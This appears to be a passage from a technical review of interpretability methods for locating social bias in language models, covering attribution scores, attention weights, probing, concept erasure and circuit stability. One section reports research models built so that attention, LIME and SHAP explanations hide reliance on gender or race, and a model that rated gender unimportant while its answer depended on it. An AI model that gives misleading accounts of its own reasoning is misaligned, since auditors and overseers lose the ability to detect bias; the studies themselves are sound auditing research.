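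The same method can be reliable in one respect but not in another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for sparse autoencoder features with the measured effects of changing those features. Scores calculated for a single input predicted the direction of an effect better than scores calculated across many inputs. They also better predicted which features mattered most, but this advantage disappeared once the comparison accounted for how active the features were.

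Scores can also differ because training produced different models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves, in the proof-checking language Lean, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature without ties. Suppose "she" and "her" carry the same information in a set of biographies. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on "she", and another a model that relies mainly on "her". A ranking must then either change between runs or be wrong about one of the models, unless it calls the two words a tie, which leaves it incomplete.

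In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They conclude that audits using SHAP to find hidden discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated, and recommend averaging scores from at least 25 models. The instability is a serious problem for claims about a training method, but it matters less for an audit of one deployed classifier, because a faithful score should change when the model does, and an average over 25 models may not describe any of them.

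### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued against reading attention weights as explanations. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) recounts that they constructed very different attention weights that left a model's predictions essentially unchanged. If a model gives the same answer whether it attends to "nurse" or to "said", its attention weights don't by themselves explain the answer.

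Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input, whereas a model learns to compute attention together with its other parameters. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. When they trained whole models to use different attention, the new patterns were less useful to a simpler classifier than the original ones. Neither side showed that attention weights generally reflect what a model relied on, so a researcher who finds high attention on "nurse" still has to test whether the word affects the output.

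### Explanations that hide reliance on a group

Two studies from 2020 showed that a model can depend on gender or race while its explanation looks harmless. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues produced models that gave little attention to gendered words but still relied on them. People who saw the attention weights believed that the predictions didn't depend on gender. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race, but LIME and SHAP both gave innocuous explanations for them.

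These researchers set out to deceive, so their results don't show how often ordinary training hides a bias, but they are evidence that a low score for a group word doesn't prove that a model is fair. This is especially true if the model's developer knows which method the auditor will use. An auditor should also test the model directly, with realistic inputs that differ only in the group they mention.

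Developers could cause a milder form of the problem by training a classifier to give group words low scores. Wang and colleagues did this to reduce bias, then checked whether attribution could find the biased predictions that remained. Deletion and most scores based on the length of a word's vector still worked. Attention became much less useful, particularly in models trained to reduce attention to group words. This is encouraging for deletion, but the models were trained to be fairer, not to hide their bias.

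A model's own account of its reasons can be misleading too. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a BBQ question in which Helen does badly in a maths interview and John does well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered that John is good at maths. Its answer depended on gender, but when asked to rate the importance of different factors, it rated gender zero.

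### Finding biased predictions and fairer models

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most direct test of attribution as an auditing tool. They also ran a deletion test on each method, so readers can check whether the most faithful methods are the best at finding bias. The bias columns give the correlations for race between a group word's score and the effect of replacing that word. "Length" and "average" again refer to the two ways of summarising a word's vector.

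| Method | BERT, deletion test | BERT, bias | Qwen3-4B, deletion test | Qwen3-4B, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 10.68 | 0.45 | 14.21 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 11.49 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, length | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 0.14 |

Higher is better in every column. Attention did worst on BERT's deletion test but tied for best at finding bias. Integrated gradients did well on Qwen's deletion test but barely helped to find bias in that model. An auditor therefore can't choose a method by its deletion results. Even the best correlation in Qwen, 0.32, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in bias.

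Attribution still did better than asking a language model to judge which verdicts relied on racial bias. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B review 4,000 verdicts by Qwen3-4B, and it flagged 399. Replacing the group word changed the probability by an average of 4.42 percentage points in the flagged comments and 2.35 in the rest. When the researchers instead flagged the half with the highest gradient scores, the average change was 5.02 points in that half and 0.09 in the other.

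That result may partly reflect how certain the classifier was. When a probability is very close to 0 or 1, the gradient is usually tiny, and replacing a word usually changes the probability little. Large gradients may therefore mark close decisions as well as biased ones. Comparing comments with similar probabilities would separate the two.

To test whether attribution could be used to choose between models, Wang and colleagues ranked versions of a classifier by the average attribution score of group words, then compared that ranking with the versions' measured unfairness on new comments. No attribution method consistently did as well as replacing group words in 200 to 500 other comments and measuring the change. For the language models, this direct measurement ranked the versions perfectly, although there were only four. It also takes less computation, needing one extra run for each alternative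 group word, while deletion scores for Qwen took 4.2 seconds per comment.

Six annotators also used the scores to judge how much 48 verdicts depended on racial bias. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with measured unfairness when they saw the size of each deletion score without its sign, and at 0.25 when they saw KernelSHAP scores. The correlation was only 0.12 for the explanations they found easiest to interpret, so explanations that were easy to interpret were not necessarily useful. The annotators didn't rate bias before seeing any scores, so it is unclear how much the scores helped.

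### Which uses survive

Attribution scores remain useful for choosing which comments a person should check first, because a mistake at that stage does little harm. They can also help in training, where developers can measure the resulting bias directly. When Wang and colleagues penalised high integrated gradients scores for racial words in BERT, the gap between black and white groups in missed toxic comments fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell by one point. But in the versions chosen for the smallest difference in accuracy between the groups, that difference rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points.

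The other good use of attribution is to find words that nobody thought to test, like "charles" in the question classifier. Here too there is an alternative. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a system that varies properties of the input and measures the effect on a model's decisions. Across three tasks, it found known biases about gender and race, and less obvious influences such as how formal the writing was. All the models it tested were influenced by factors that did not appear in their written reasoning.

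A fair test would start with classifiers that researchers had trained to rely on group words, at several known strengths. Some should also be trained to hide that reliance. Attribution methods would have to predict how much, and in which direction, a classifier's score changes when someone replaces a group word in an ordinary comment. A competing auditor would get the same number of model runs and use them all to test word replacements. Attribution would be worth the extra computation if it found more of the planted bias, or found it in words the auditor hadn't thought to replace.

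## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe that reads "female" from GPT-2's activations at "nurse" doesn't show that later layers use this information to choose "she". In the mortgage study, for example, Gemma's activations differed by race but its approval rates did not. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) that a successful probe is no evidence for or against the model using the information.

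An alternative is to remove the property from the activations and let the model continue. If the model uses the property, its predictions should get worse. If they don't change, the property probably wasn't contributing to them at that point.

### Projecting a property away

Elazar and colleagues removed properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). INLP starts with an ordinary linear probe, whose weights w define a direction. It then subtracts the part of each activation vector h that lies along this direction:

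h′ = h − (w · h ÷ w · w) × w

The probe's score for h′ is the same for every text, so the probe becomes useless.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first is positive for nurses and negative for surgeons, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. A female nurse is at (1, 3) and a male nurse at (1, −3). If a gender probe has the weights (0, 1), its score for the female nurse is 3, and the projection moves her to (1, 3) − 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 0). The male nurse also moves to (1, 0), so the projection removes gender and leaves profession unchanged.

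In a real model, one such projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can often predict gender from another direction. INLP trains a second probe on the projected activations, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, a collection of fixed word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased words from female-biased ones fell from 100% to 49.3%.

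### Probe accuracy and use in BERT

Elazar and colleagues removed six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT could see the word in this version of the test, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as they had removed for each property.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Right word, property removed (%) | Right word, random directions removed (%) |
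|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Types of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. But BERT's predictions got slightly better after that information was removed. Grammatical relations were the hardest property for the probe, and removing them hurt BERT's predictions the most. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removal hurt predictions was close to zero.

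Six properties are too few to show that probe accuracy and the model's use of a property are unrelated in general, but the phrase results show that a model can contain information that a probe can read without using it at a given layer. The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions and removing random directions did almost as much harm.

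Information that a model doesn't use in its last layer may still have been used in an earlier one. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases start had its largest effect, though still a small one, in layers 5 and 7. Later layers can also rebuild what a researcher removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about basic parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate. So if erasing gender at "nurse" in one layer doesn't change GPT-2's choice of pronoun, this may show only that GPT-2 can work out the gender again.

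### Smaller edits with LEACE

Removing hundreds of directions is likely to destroy other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing one direction, the difference between the two groups' averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if every group has the same average activation, and that this is the only way to achieve it. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change:

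h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − h̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation over all texts. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

The researchers repeated the experiment on basic parts of speech in BERT. LEACE removed 17 directions, compared with 360 for 20 rounds of INLP. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the two methods gave different locations for where BERT uses the property. A removal experiment can therefore give the wrong location if the method removes too much.

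*LEACE* also reports a gender test with a classifier that predicts professions from BERT's activations for short biographies. Erasing gender from the activations cut the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. This is good evidence that the original classifier used gender. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

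### Gender that survives removal

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that earlier methods for debiasing word vectors mostly hide gender bias, because one can still recover it from the distances between supposedly neutral words. INLP has a similar limitation, since a small neural network could still classify the words by gender with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds on GloVe. Feed-forward blocks are nonlinear too, so a language model may be able to use information that no linear probe can find. If a model's output doesn't change after a linear removal, the model may still be using gender.

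Nonlinear traces can't explain why the gap returned in the biographies, because the refitted classifier was linear. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe a more likely reason. Suppose that a dataset contains equal numbers of women and men, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. In the two-number example, LEACE would then produce these positions:

| Biography | Before | After LEACE |
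|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 3) | (0.4, 0) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (1.6, 0) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −3) | (−0.4, 0) |

The average is now (0, 0) for women and for men, so a linear probe trained on everyone fails. Among nurses alone, though, the first number still separates women from men perfectly. He and colleagues prove that, when a task and a group are correlated, any edit that hides the group from linear probes both overall and within each task label must also remove all linear information about the task. They found such leaks in four image models, not in language models. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem in 2020, and for biographies they trained each INLP probe on people from a single profession.

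Anyone studying stereotypes will run into this problem, because the correlation between nursing and women is what they want to study. Making the averages equal for women and men also changes how the model represents nurses, and that change alone could affect the output.

### Removing the wrong property

A probe can also learn the wrong direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a gender probe may rely partly on profession even when gender alone would give it perfect accuracy.

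Two borderline biographies added to the example are enough to cause this: a female nurse at (1, 1) and a male surgeon at (−1, −1). The second number still identifies everyone's gender. But many linear classifiers look for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the groups, and here that boundary has the weights (1, 1), because profession helps to separate the borderline cases. INLP's first projection then has these effects on the original four:

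| Biography | Before | Probe's score | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 3) | 4 | (−1, 1) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | −2 | (2, −2) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | 2 | (−2, 2) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −3) | −4 | (1, −1) |

Before the projection, a fair classifier that uses only the first number, and outputs "nurse" if it is positive, was right about all four people. Afterwards it labels both women as surgeons and both men as nurses. A researcher running an amnesic test would see its accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that it had relied on gender. A second round of INLP would leave everyone at (0, 0).

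Kumar and colleagues also tested this on real and synthetic text, starting with classifiers that did not use the unwanted property. INLP either made them use it or reduced their accuracy. It removed more useful information when the property was more strongly correlated with the task.

As a control for lost information, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels for the property they had removed, retrained the final step, and checked whether performance recovered. For basic parts of speech it recovered fully, to 97.3%. However, this control would miss the error in the example. Given each person's gender, a retrained classifier could work out the profession by doubling the first number and then adding 3 for women or subtracting 3 for men, and the recovery would wrongly suggest that only gender had been missing.

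### From a stereotype probe to the model's preferences

These experiments mostly concern grammar or a classifier for professions. In *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe for stereotypes can be used to find the parts of a model that produce them. They trained classifiers on six models, including BERT and T5, to recognise stereotyping sentences. They then used Shapley values to estimate how much each attention head contributed to the classifier's accuracy. About 15% to 30% of the heads accounted for most of that accuracy.

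Switching off the highest-ranked heads also changed the models' own preferences. In T5-base, removing 62 heads brought the StereoSet stereotype score to within 0.11 points of the ideal 50 and raised the combined score by 3.09 points. BERT and RoBERTa performed almost as well on standard language tasks without the heads, with the largest drops on two tasks with little training data.

It is less clear that the probe is responsible for the improvement. Ma and colleagues tried removing different numbers of heads and highlighted the number with the best combined score, so chance alone would probably produce some improvement. In Flan-T5-base, the combined score was higher after removing 131 heads than after removing 11, although the model's language had got worse. BERT's score also improved when they removed heads ranked for RoBERTa, and RoBERTa's improved, though less consistently, when they removed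 heads ranked for BERT. Ma and colleagues see this as a sign that rankings may transfer between models. But there is little reason to expect heads in the same position to have the same function in two separately trained models, so removing many heads may improve the score regardless of which ones they are.

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, a newer thesis by Alex D'Souza, applied the method to GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B and got a much weaker result. The probe received activations for the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a StereoSet item and had to pick the stereotyped one. It was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. D'Souza then ranked the units inside the most important heads. Removing about 5% of the units from the probe's input reduced its accuracy to chance.

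Setting the top units to zero while the models ran barely changed the stereotype score, which moved from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama. Out of 4,229 items, that is a net change of about five for GPT-2 and 23 for Llama. On the half of the items that pair two sentences, GPT-2 started at 50.16, so it had almost no preference to remove. On the other half, where it did have a preference, its score only fell from 61.78 to 61.68.

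### Redundancy or a poor choice of units

D'Souza attributes the result to redundancy. If many units contribute to one "bias direction" in the residual stream, the remaining units can still carry the stereotype after some are removed. A probe trained only on the word embeddings was 73% accurate, so the information is present before any attention head runs, and later heads can retrieve it again.

The other possibility is that the method chose the wrong units. Shapley values measured each unit's importance to the probe, a separate network with two hidden layers, and the probe may have relied on a small part of the available information. Its accuracy would then fall sharply without those units, even if the other 95% contained the same information. Training a new probe on the remaining units would help separate the two explanations. If the new probe succeeded, redundancy would be plausible. If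 it failed and the model's preferences still didn't change, the preferences must depend on something the probe doesn't detect.

The probe's task makes the second explanation quite likely. One StereoSet item says that "the Hispanic" is usually "dirty", "clean" or "paper". The probe receives activations for the finished sentences, so it can often succeed by detecting that "dirty" is an insult. The stereotype score depends on the probability the model assigns to "dirty" after text about a Hispanic person. Detecting an insult and predicting one are different tasks and may involve different units. The embedding probe's accuracy fits this explanation, because embeddings contain information about separate words but not about how they combine.

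### Selective features with small effects

D'Souza also selected units without a probe, by dividing each unit's activation on stereotyped sentences by its activation on the other versions. The most extreme ratio was over 700,000. But switching off the 100 highest-scoring units of each kind, one at a time, made the stereotype less likely by 0.03% or less on average, and over 40% of these changes made it more likely. A unit that is barely active on either kind of sentence can still have a high ratio, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a large result.

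Munigety compared selectivity with causal effect more directly, using sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small. The model did the task from the patching experiments, in which it has to work out that John gave the book to Mary. Each feature responded strongly when one name was the right answer and weakly when the same name was the wrong one. Munigety measured selectivity as the ratio of the two activations, and causal effect as the drop in the right name's logit lead over the wrong name after removing the feature.

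| Feature for | Selectivity ratio | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |

Across the ten features tested, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. The three most selective features had below-average effects, so ranking by selectivity would not have put the features with the largest effects first. The result doesn't show that unselective features matter more, because a correlation of this size could be chance with only ten features, and all ten came from the top of a selectivity ranking.

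Munigety also removed 15 selective features together, and GPT-2 still chose the right name in 98% of sentences. Each feature responds mainly to one name and each sentence contains two names, so most of the 15 would have been irrelevant to any given sentence, and the result is not strong evidence of redundancy.

After the sentences were reworded, the features still identified the right names perfectly, but the effect of removing a feature fell by more than half, from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. This shows more clearly that a feature can remain an excellent detector while the model relies on it less.

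### Tracing the features behind a probe

Defenders of probing can accept all this and use probes only to find candidates. Elazar and colleagues describe their own method this way, since there is no point in removing a property that a probe can't find. It is harder to get from an accurate probe to the parts of the model that matter.

Palit and colleagues do this by treating the probe's score as the output to explain. They approximate the model's feed-forward blocks with sparse features and trace which features raised the score on a given prompt. They then do the same for the next word and compare the two sets of features. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B, where the probe's original scores were 102.5 for toxicity and 41.9 for truthfulness.

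| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed (%) | Truthfulness score | Next word changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's set | 41.3 | 0 | 29.8 | 25 |
| Only in the next word's set | 101.8 | 100 | 41.8 | 100 |
| In both sets | 36.5 | 38 | 2.9 | 67 |

Palit and colleagues conclude that recognising a concept and producing a word rely on separate mechanisms. The first two rows support this, especially for toxicity, but the way the features were selected makes this result likely. If the tracing method works, features it links only to the probe should have little effect on the next word. The last row is more relevant to whether the model uses what the probe reads. Features in both sets had the largest effect on the probe's score and also changed many of the words. For truthfulness, removing them reduced the score almost to zero.

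Tracing can also reveal what a probe detects. Two features in the first layer explained much of the toxicity score. One responded to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to swear words and slurs. A similar check on D'Souza's probe could show whether it detects stereotypes or just insults.

For the nurse sentence, a researcher could train a probe for stereotyped gender at the profession word, then trace which features contribute to the probe's output and which contribute to the difference between the logits of "she" and "he". Features that contribute to both would be the best candidates for carrying the stereotype.

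### Evidence of use and evidence of idleness

Exchanging the gender information would be a safer way to test those candidates than removing it. The researcher could give "nurse" the value that "carpenter" has along the probe's direction and leave everything else alone, which keeps that value within the range found in ordinary text. If GPT-2 uses the information, "she" should then lose much of its lead over "he", while the text that follows should still be about a nurse. An equally large change along a direction for "medical" should affect that lead much less. This comparison is needed because the probe may have learned a mixture of gender and profession, as in Kumar and colleagues' proof.

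Showing that the model does not use the information is harder. An unchanged pronoun would be evidence of this only if new probes, including nonlinear ones, also failed to find the original gender in the edited activations and in every later layer. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to pronouns, because the model might still use a nurse's presumed gender when someone asks what salary to offer.

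## Do the located parts stay the same across prompts, groups and models?

If GPT-2 links nurses with women through a particular set of connections, those connections should affect the pronoun it predicts after both "The nurse said that" and "Everyone thanked the nurse because". If a search finds different connections for each sentence, it has located only how the model processes those sentences, and a developer who removed one set would still see the same stereotype in the next prompt.

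A model may well store its stereotypes about nurses and about Afghans in different places, so a difference between groups can be a real finding. But if the located parts change when the same question is reworded, that counts against the claim that the stereotype is stored there, or against the method used to locate it.

Researchers usually measure stability as the intersection over union of two sets of located parts, which is the number of parts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 400 that share 100 parts have an overlap of 100 ÷ 700, or 14%. Whether 14% is high depends on how much overlap would be expected by chance. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges (connections between components), so two random sets of 400 edges would share about five, an overlap of 0.6%.

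### Nationality and gender in GPT-2 and Llama-2

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) used edge attribution patching on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. For nationality, the models continued "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", with each of 224 nationalities in place of "Afghan". A sentiment classifier judged whether each of the ten most probable next words made the sentence positive or negative. For gender, the models continued "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised", with each of 320 professions in place of "doctor", and the researchers counted male and female words. The corrupted prompts used "Emirati" and "broadcaster", which had shown little or no bias.

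The important edges for nationality and for gender barely overlapped, and a second search with sparse autoencoder features gave a similar result. Gamboa and colleagues found heavy overlap between the neurons for different types of bias, but the two findings may not conflict, because the answers to their prompts were always words naming a group. Here, the answer is an adjective in one test and a pronoun in the other, and the edges that produce those two kinds of word would probably differ even in an unbiased model.

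Surprisingly, the edges overlapped substantially between the two gender sentences, which describe opposite events, but very little between the nationality sentences, which differ only in "As expected,".

One possible reason is that the bias changed. GPT-2 Small leaned positive about 92 nationalities with the shorter sentence and 141 with the longer one, so its leaning changed for at least 49. In GPT-2 Large the number fell from 139 to 69. Chandna and colleagues searched separately for edges behind positive and negative leanings, so the searches for the two wordings covered partly different nationalities. The gender split in GPT-2 Small hardly changed, with 293 and 291 professions leaning male. A change in bias can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-2 leaned positive about 216 nationalities with either wording, and the researchers don't report it as an exception.

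They also trained the models further on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test sentences. The bias didn't change, but the important edges changed noticeably in all three models. If those edges stored the association, it is hard to see why they would change when the bias didn't. But many edges may have nearly equal scores, so a small change to the weights could reorder the list without moving the association. Repeating the search on the original model with a different sample of nationalities would show how much the list changes without further training.

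### Forty per cent of the edges

Chandna and colleagues' figures make it hard to accept their conclusion that bias is concentrated in a few edges and layers. To cut the measured bias by 90%, they had to ablate up to 40% of the edges, taken in order of importance, in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. That is about 13,000 edges in GPT-2 Small and 637,000 in Llama-2. In Llama-2, they locate the bias in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, which is 14 of the model's 32 layers.

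Even those percentages may overstate the support for the claim. The measure was the total probability of positive (or male) words among the ten most likely, which also falls if the model can no longer produce a sensible adjective. The study reports no comparison with randomly chosen edges. For nationality in both versions of GPT-2, the highest-scoring edge ran from the last feed-forward block to the logits, a connection that probably matters for predicting almost any next word.

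The top edges matter more than the rest. The researchers took activations from a corrupted input and substituted them on the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, the top 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and the top 3,000 in Llama-2. They measured the effect on bias and on two unrelated tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and recognising names of people, places and organisations. Each cell gives the percentage change in bias, grammar and name recognition, in that order.

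| Sentence used to choose the edges | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan people are so | −35.9 / −22.6 / −20.4 | +8.9 / −3.1 / −6.0 | −9.2 / −2.1 / −0.0 |
| As expected, Afghan people are so | −30.4 / −18.1 / −12.6 | −71.3 / −4.7 / −3.4 | −35.4 / −0.0 / +0.0 |
| The doctor did a mistake | −21.9 / −0.7 / −2.7 | −2.9 / −6.4 / −0.2 | −28.8 / −5.7 / −6.3 |
| The doctor did a miracle | −19.9 / −2.6 / −2.8 | −1.2 / −10.0 / −1.2 | −25.0 / −7.1 / −3.9 |

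In GPT-2 Small, about 1% of the edges accounted for a third of the nationality bias, but corrupting them also lowered the model's grammar score by about a fifth. In GPT-2 Large, the edges chosen for gender mattered more for grammar than for gender bias. The cleanest result was in Llama-2, where bias fell by 35% with almost no loss in grammar score, but only with one of the two nationality sentences. In GPT-2 Large, adding "As expected," changed the result from a 9% increase in bias to a 71% reduction.

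The side effects are hard to attribute to shared components. For the grammar task, the corrupted input was the same sentence with every noun replaced by "XYZ", and feeding a model activations from this nonsense could do harm whichever 400 edges were chosen.

### Racial bias in price estimates

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, tested stability by effect instead of overlap. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct what to offer for an item, such as a car, sold by someone with a typically Black or typically White name. They used 64 names and collected 100 answers for each. The measure of bias is

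(average offer, Black names − average offer, White names) ÷ standard deviation

The researchers picked the ten products with the largest gaps out of 30, and the average over those ten was −0.59. They then switched off neurons or attention heads chosen in three ways and measured the bias on the same ten products.

| Prompts used to choose the parts | Bias, neurons off | Bias, heads off |
|---|---|---|
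| The same product | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Intervening on neurons chosen outside the purchase setting removed 37% of the bias, and intervening on heads removed only 3%. Ma and colleagues describe this as a failure to transfer from financial decisions to commercial transactions. But the last row pools nine prompts, and only three of them concern finance (investments, school fees and childcare). The others ask about things like the cost of medical services or the hours someone should spend on pottery.

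The number of parts also differs between the rows. In the second and third rows, the researchers kept only parts selected on all nine prompts. The last row has the fewest parts, so its smaller effect may simply reflect a smaller change to the model.

The selection rule may also have picked many neurons that have nothing to do with race. Ma and colleagues scored each neuron by its activation times its outgoing weights, then chose neurons in the top 40% for Black names but outside the top 35% for White names. Even if the two rankings were identical, the rule would select the 5% of neurons ranked between 35% and 40%. The sets from other settings shared 12% to 16% of their neurons with the purchase sets. Random sets would share at least 5%, and neurons of middling importance on one prompt are likely to be of middling importance on another.

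Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias is partly general and partly specific to its context, and that the law should therefore place responsibility on the companies that deploy a model for a particular use. The decline from row to row fits this account, but it is weak support for a legal rule because it comes from one model and one way of choosing parts. Retraining the model might still reduce bias in every setting, even if no set of neurons transfers between settings.

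### One neuron, several meanings

A part's apparent function can also change with the texts used to study it. Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with four collections of sentences. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, its top sentences described events on particular dates. In novels, they described people handling objects, such as taking a business card from a pocket.

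The researchers then read the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons, along with sets of random sentences, without knowing which were which. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there, some much more readily than others. Random directions produced patterns in 82% of sets, as often as neurons did, which fits this explanation. But the neurons tested were coordinates of BERT's final vector, so the result doesn't show that units inside feed-forward blocks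 are equally misleading.

Benchmark sentences for social associations cover a very narrow range of text, so they can mislead about what a neuron responds to. If the StereoSet sentences that most activate a neuron all insult a nationality, the same neuron might still respond to population statistics in Wikipedia.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* also contains evidence of stable meaning. The researchers sorted the sentences in each of the four collections into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted the words in each group. For 70 of the 768 neurons, the frequency of "she" rose or fell steadily with activation in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. BERT seems to represent something about "she" consistently, but it spreads this over many neurons, and someone who read only the ten sentences that activate a neuron most would probably miss it.

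*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to one next word should not be subject to the illusion, because their role is to predict that word in any context. Its examples for each neuron came from at least two kinds of text. The argument would apply to a neuron that promotes "she", but like the neurons Kavuri and colleagues found, that neuron would promote it for "actress" as well as "nurse".

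### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a set of components and edges that together produce a behaviour, and most searches are based on the assumption that each behaviour has only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues tested this assumption, mainly on GPT-2 Small, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). They trained a mask to select a small set of edges that could do a task when every other edge was set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier solutions.

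Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name every time on sentences such as those in which John gives a book to Mary. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, while random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. A task closer to social associations required GPT-2 to continue "Margaret is describing" with "herself" rather than "himself". Two circuits for this task got 96.0% and 95.3% right, with an overlap of 6.2%. This task tests group recognition rather than stereotypes, but nothing suggests that stereotypes would be easier to locate.

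Simple addition shows how this can happen. Suppose "she" starts 4 points behind "he", and four edges add 1, 4, 2 and 3 points to its logit. The first two add 5, which is enough for "she" to win, and so do the last two. Chen and colleagues generalise this with a counting argument. Let s be the number of edges in a circuit, B the largest effect of one edge, δ the difference one is willing to ignore, and D the number of outputs to match across all prompts. Two different circuits must have nearly the same total effect if

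number of possible circuits with s edges > (2sB ÷ δ + 1)ᴰ

The left side is enormous in a large model. But the argument treats effects as additive, and it shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the whole model is a separate assumption. Because D is an exponent, the condition quickly becomes harder to meet as the number of prompts grows.

In the example with four edges, removing one pair leaves the other to produce "she". But in GPT-2, removing the first circuit left 93% of the second one's edges in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. Either the second circuit depends heavily on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it succeeds only when the rest of the network is switched off. Chen and colleagues believe that both circuits are active in ordinary use, but this result doesn't support that view. The search may also have built a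 working circuit instead of finding one, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Searching for circuits that make GPT-2 choose the wrong name would test for that.

### The case for stable parts

Researchers who believe in localisation can argue that much of the instability comes from the search method. When Chen and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the names in the prompts, edge attribution patching returned different edges. Chandna and colleagues used that method, so some of the instability they found may be noise. With another method, edge pruning, the minimum overlap between circuits was 6% when they only had to predict the right name and 34% when they had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for every word.

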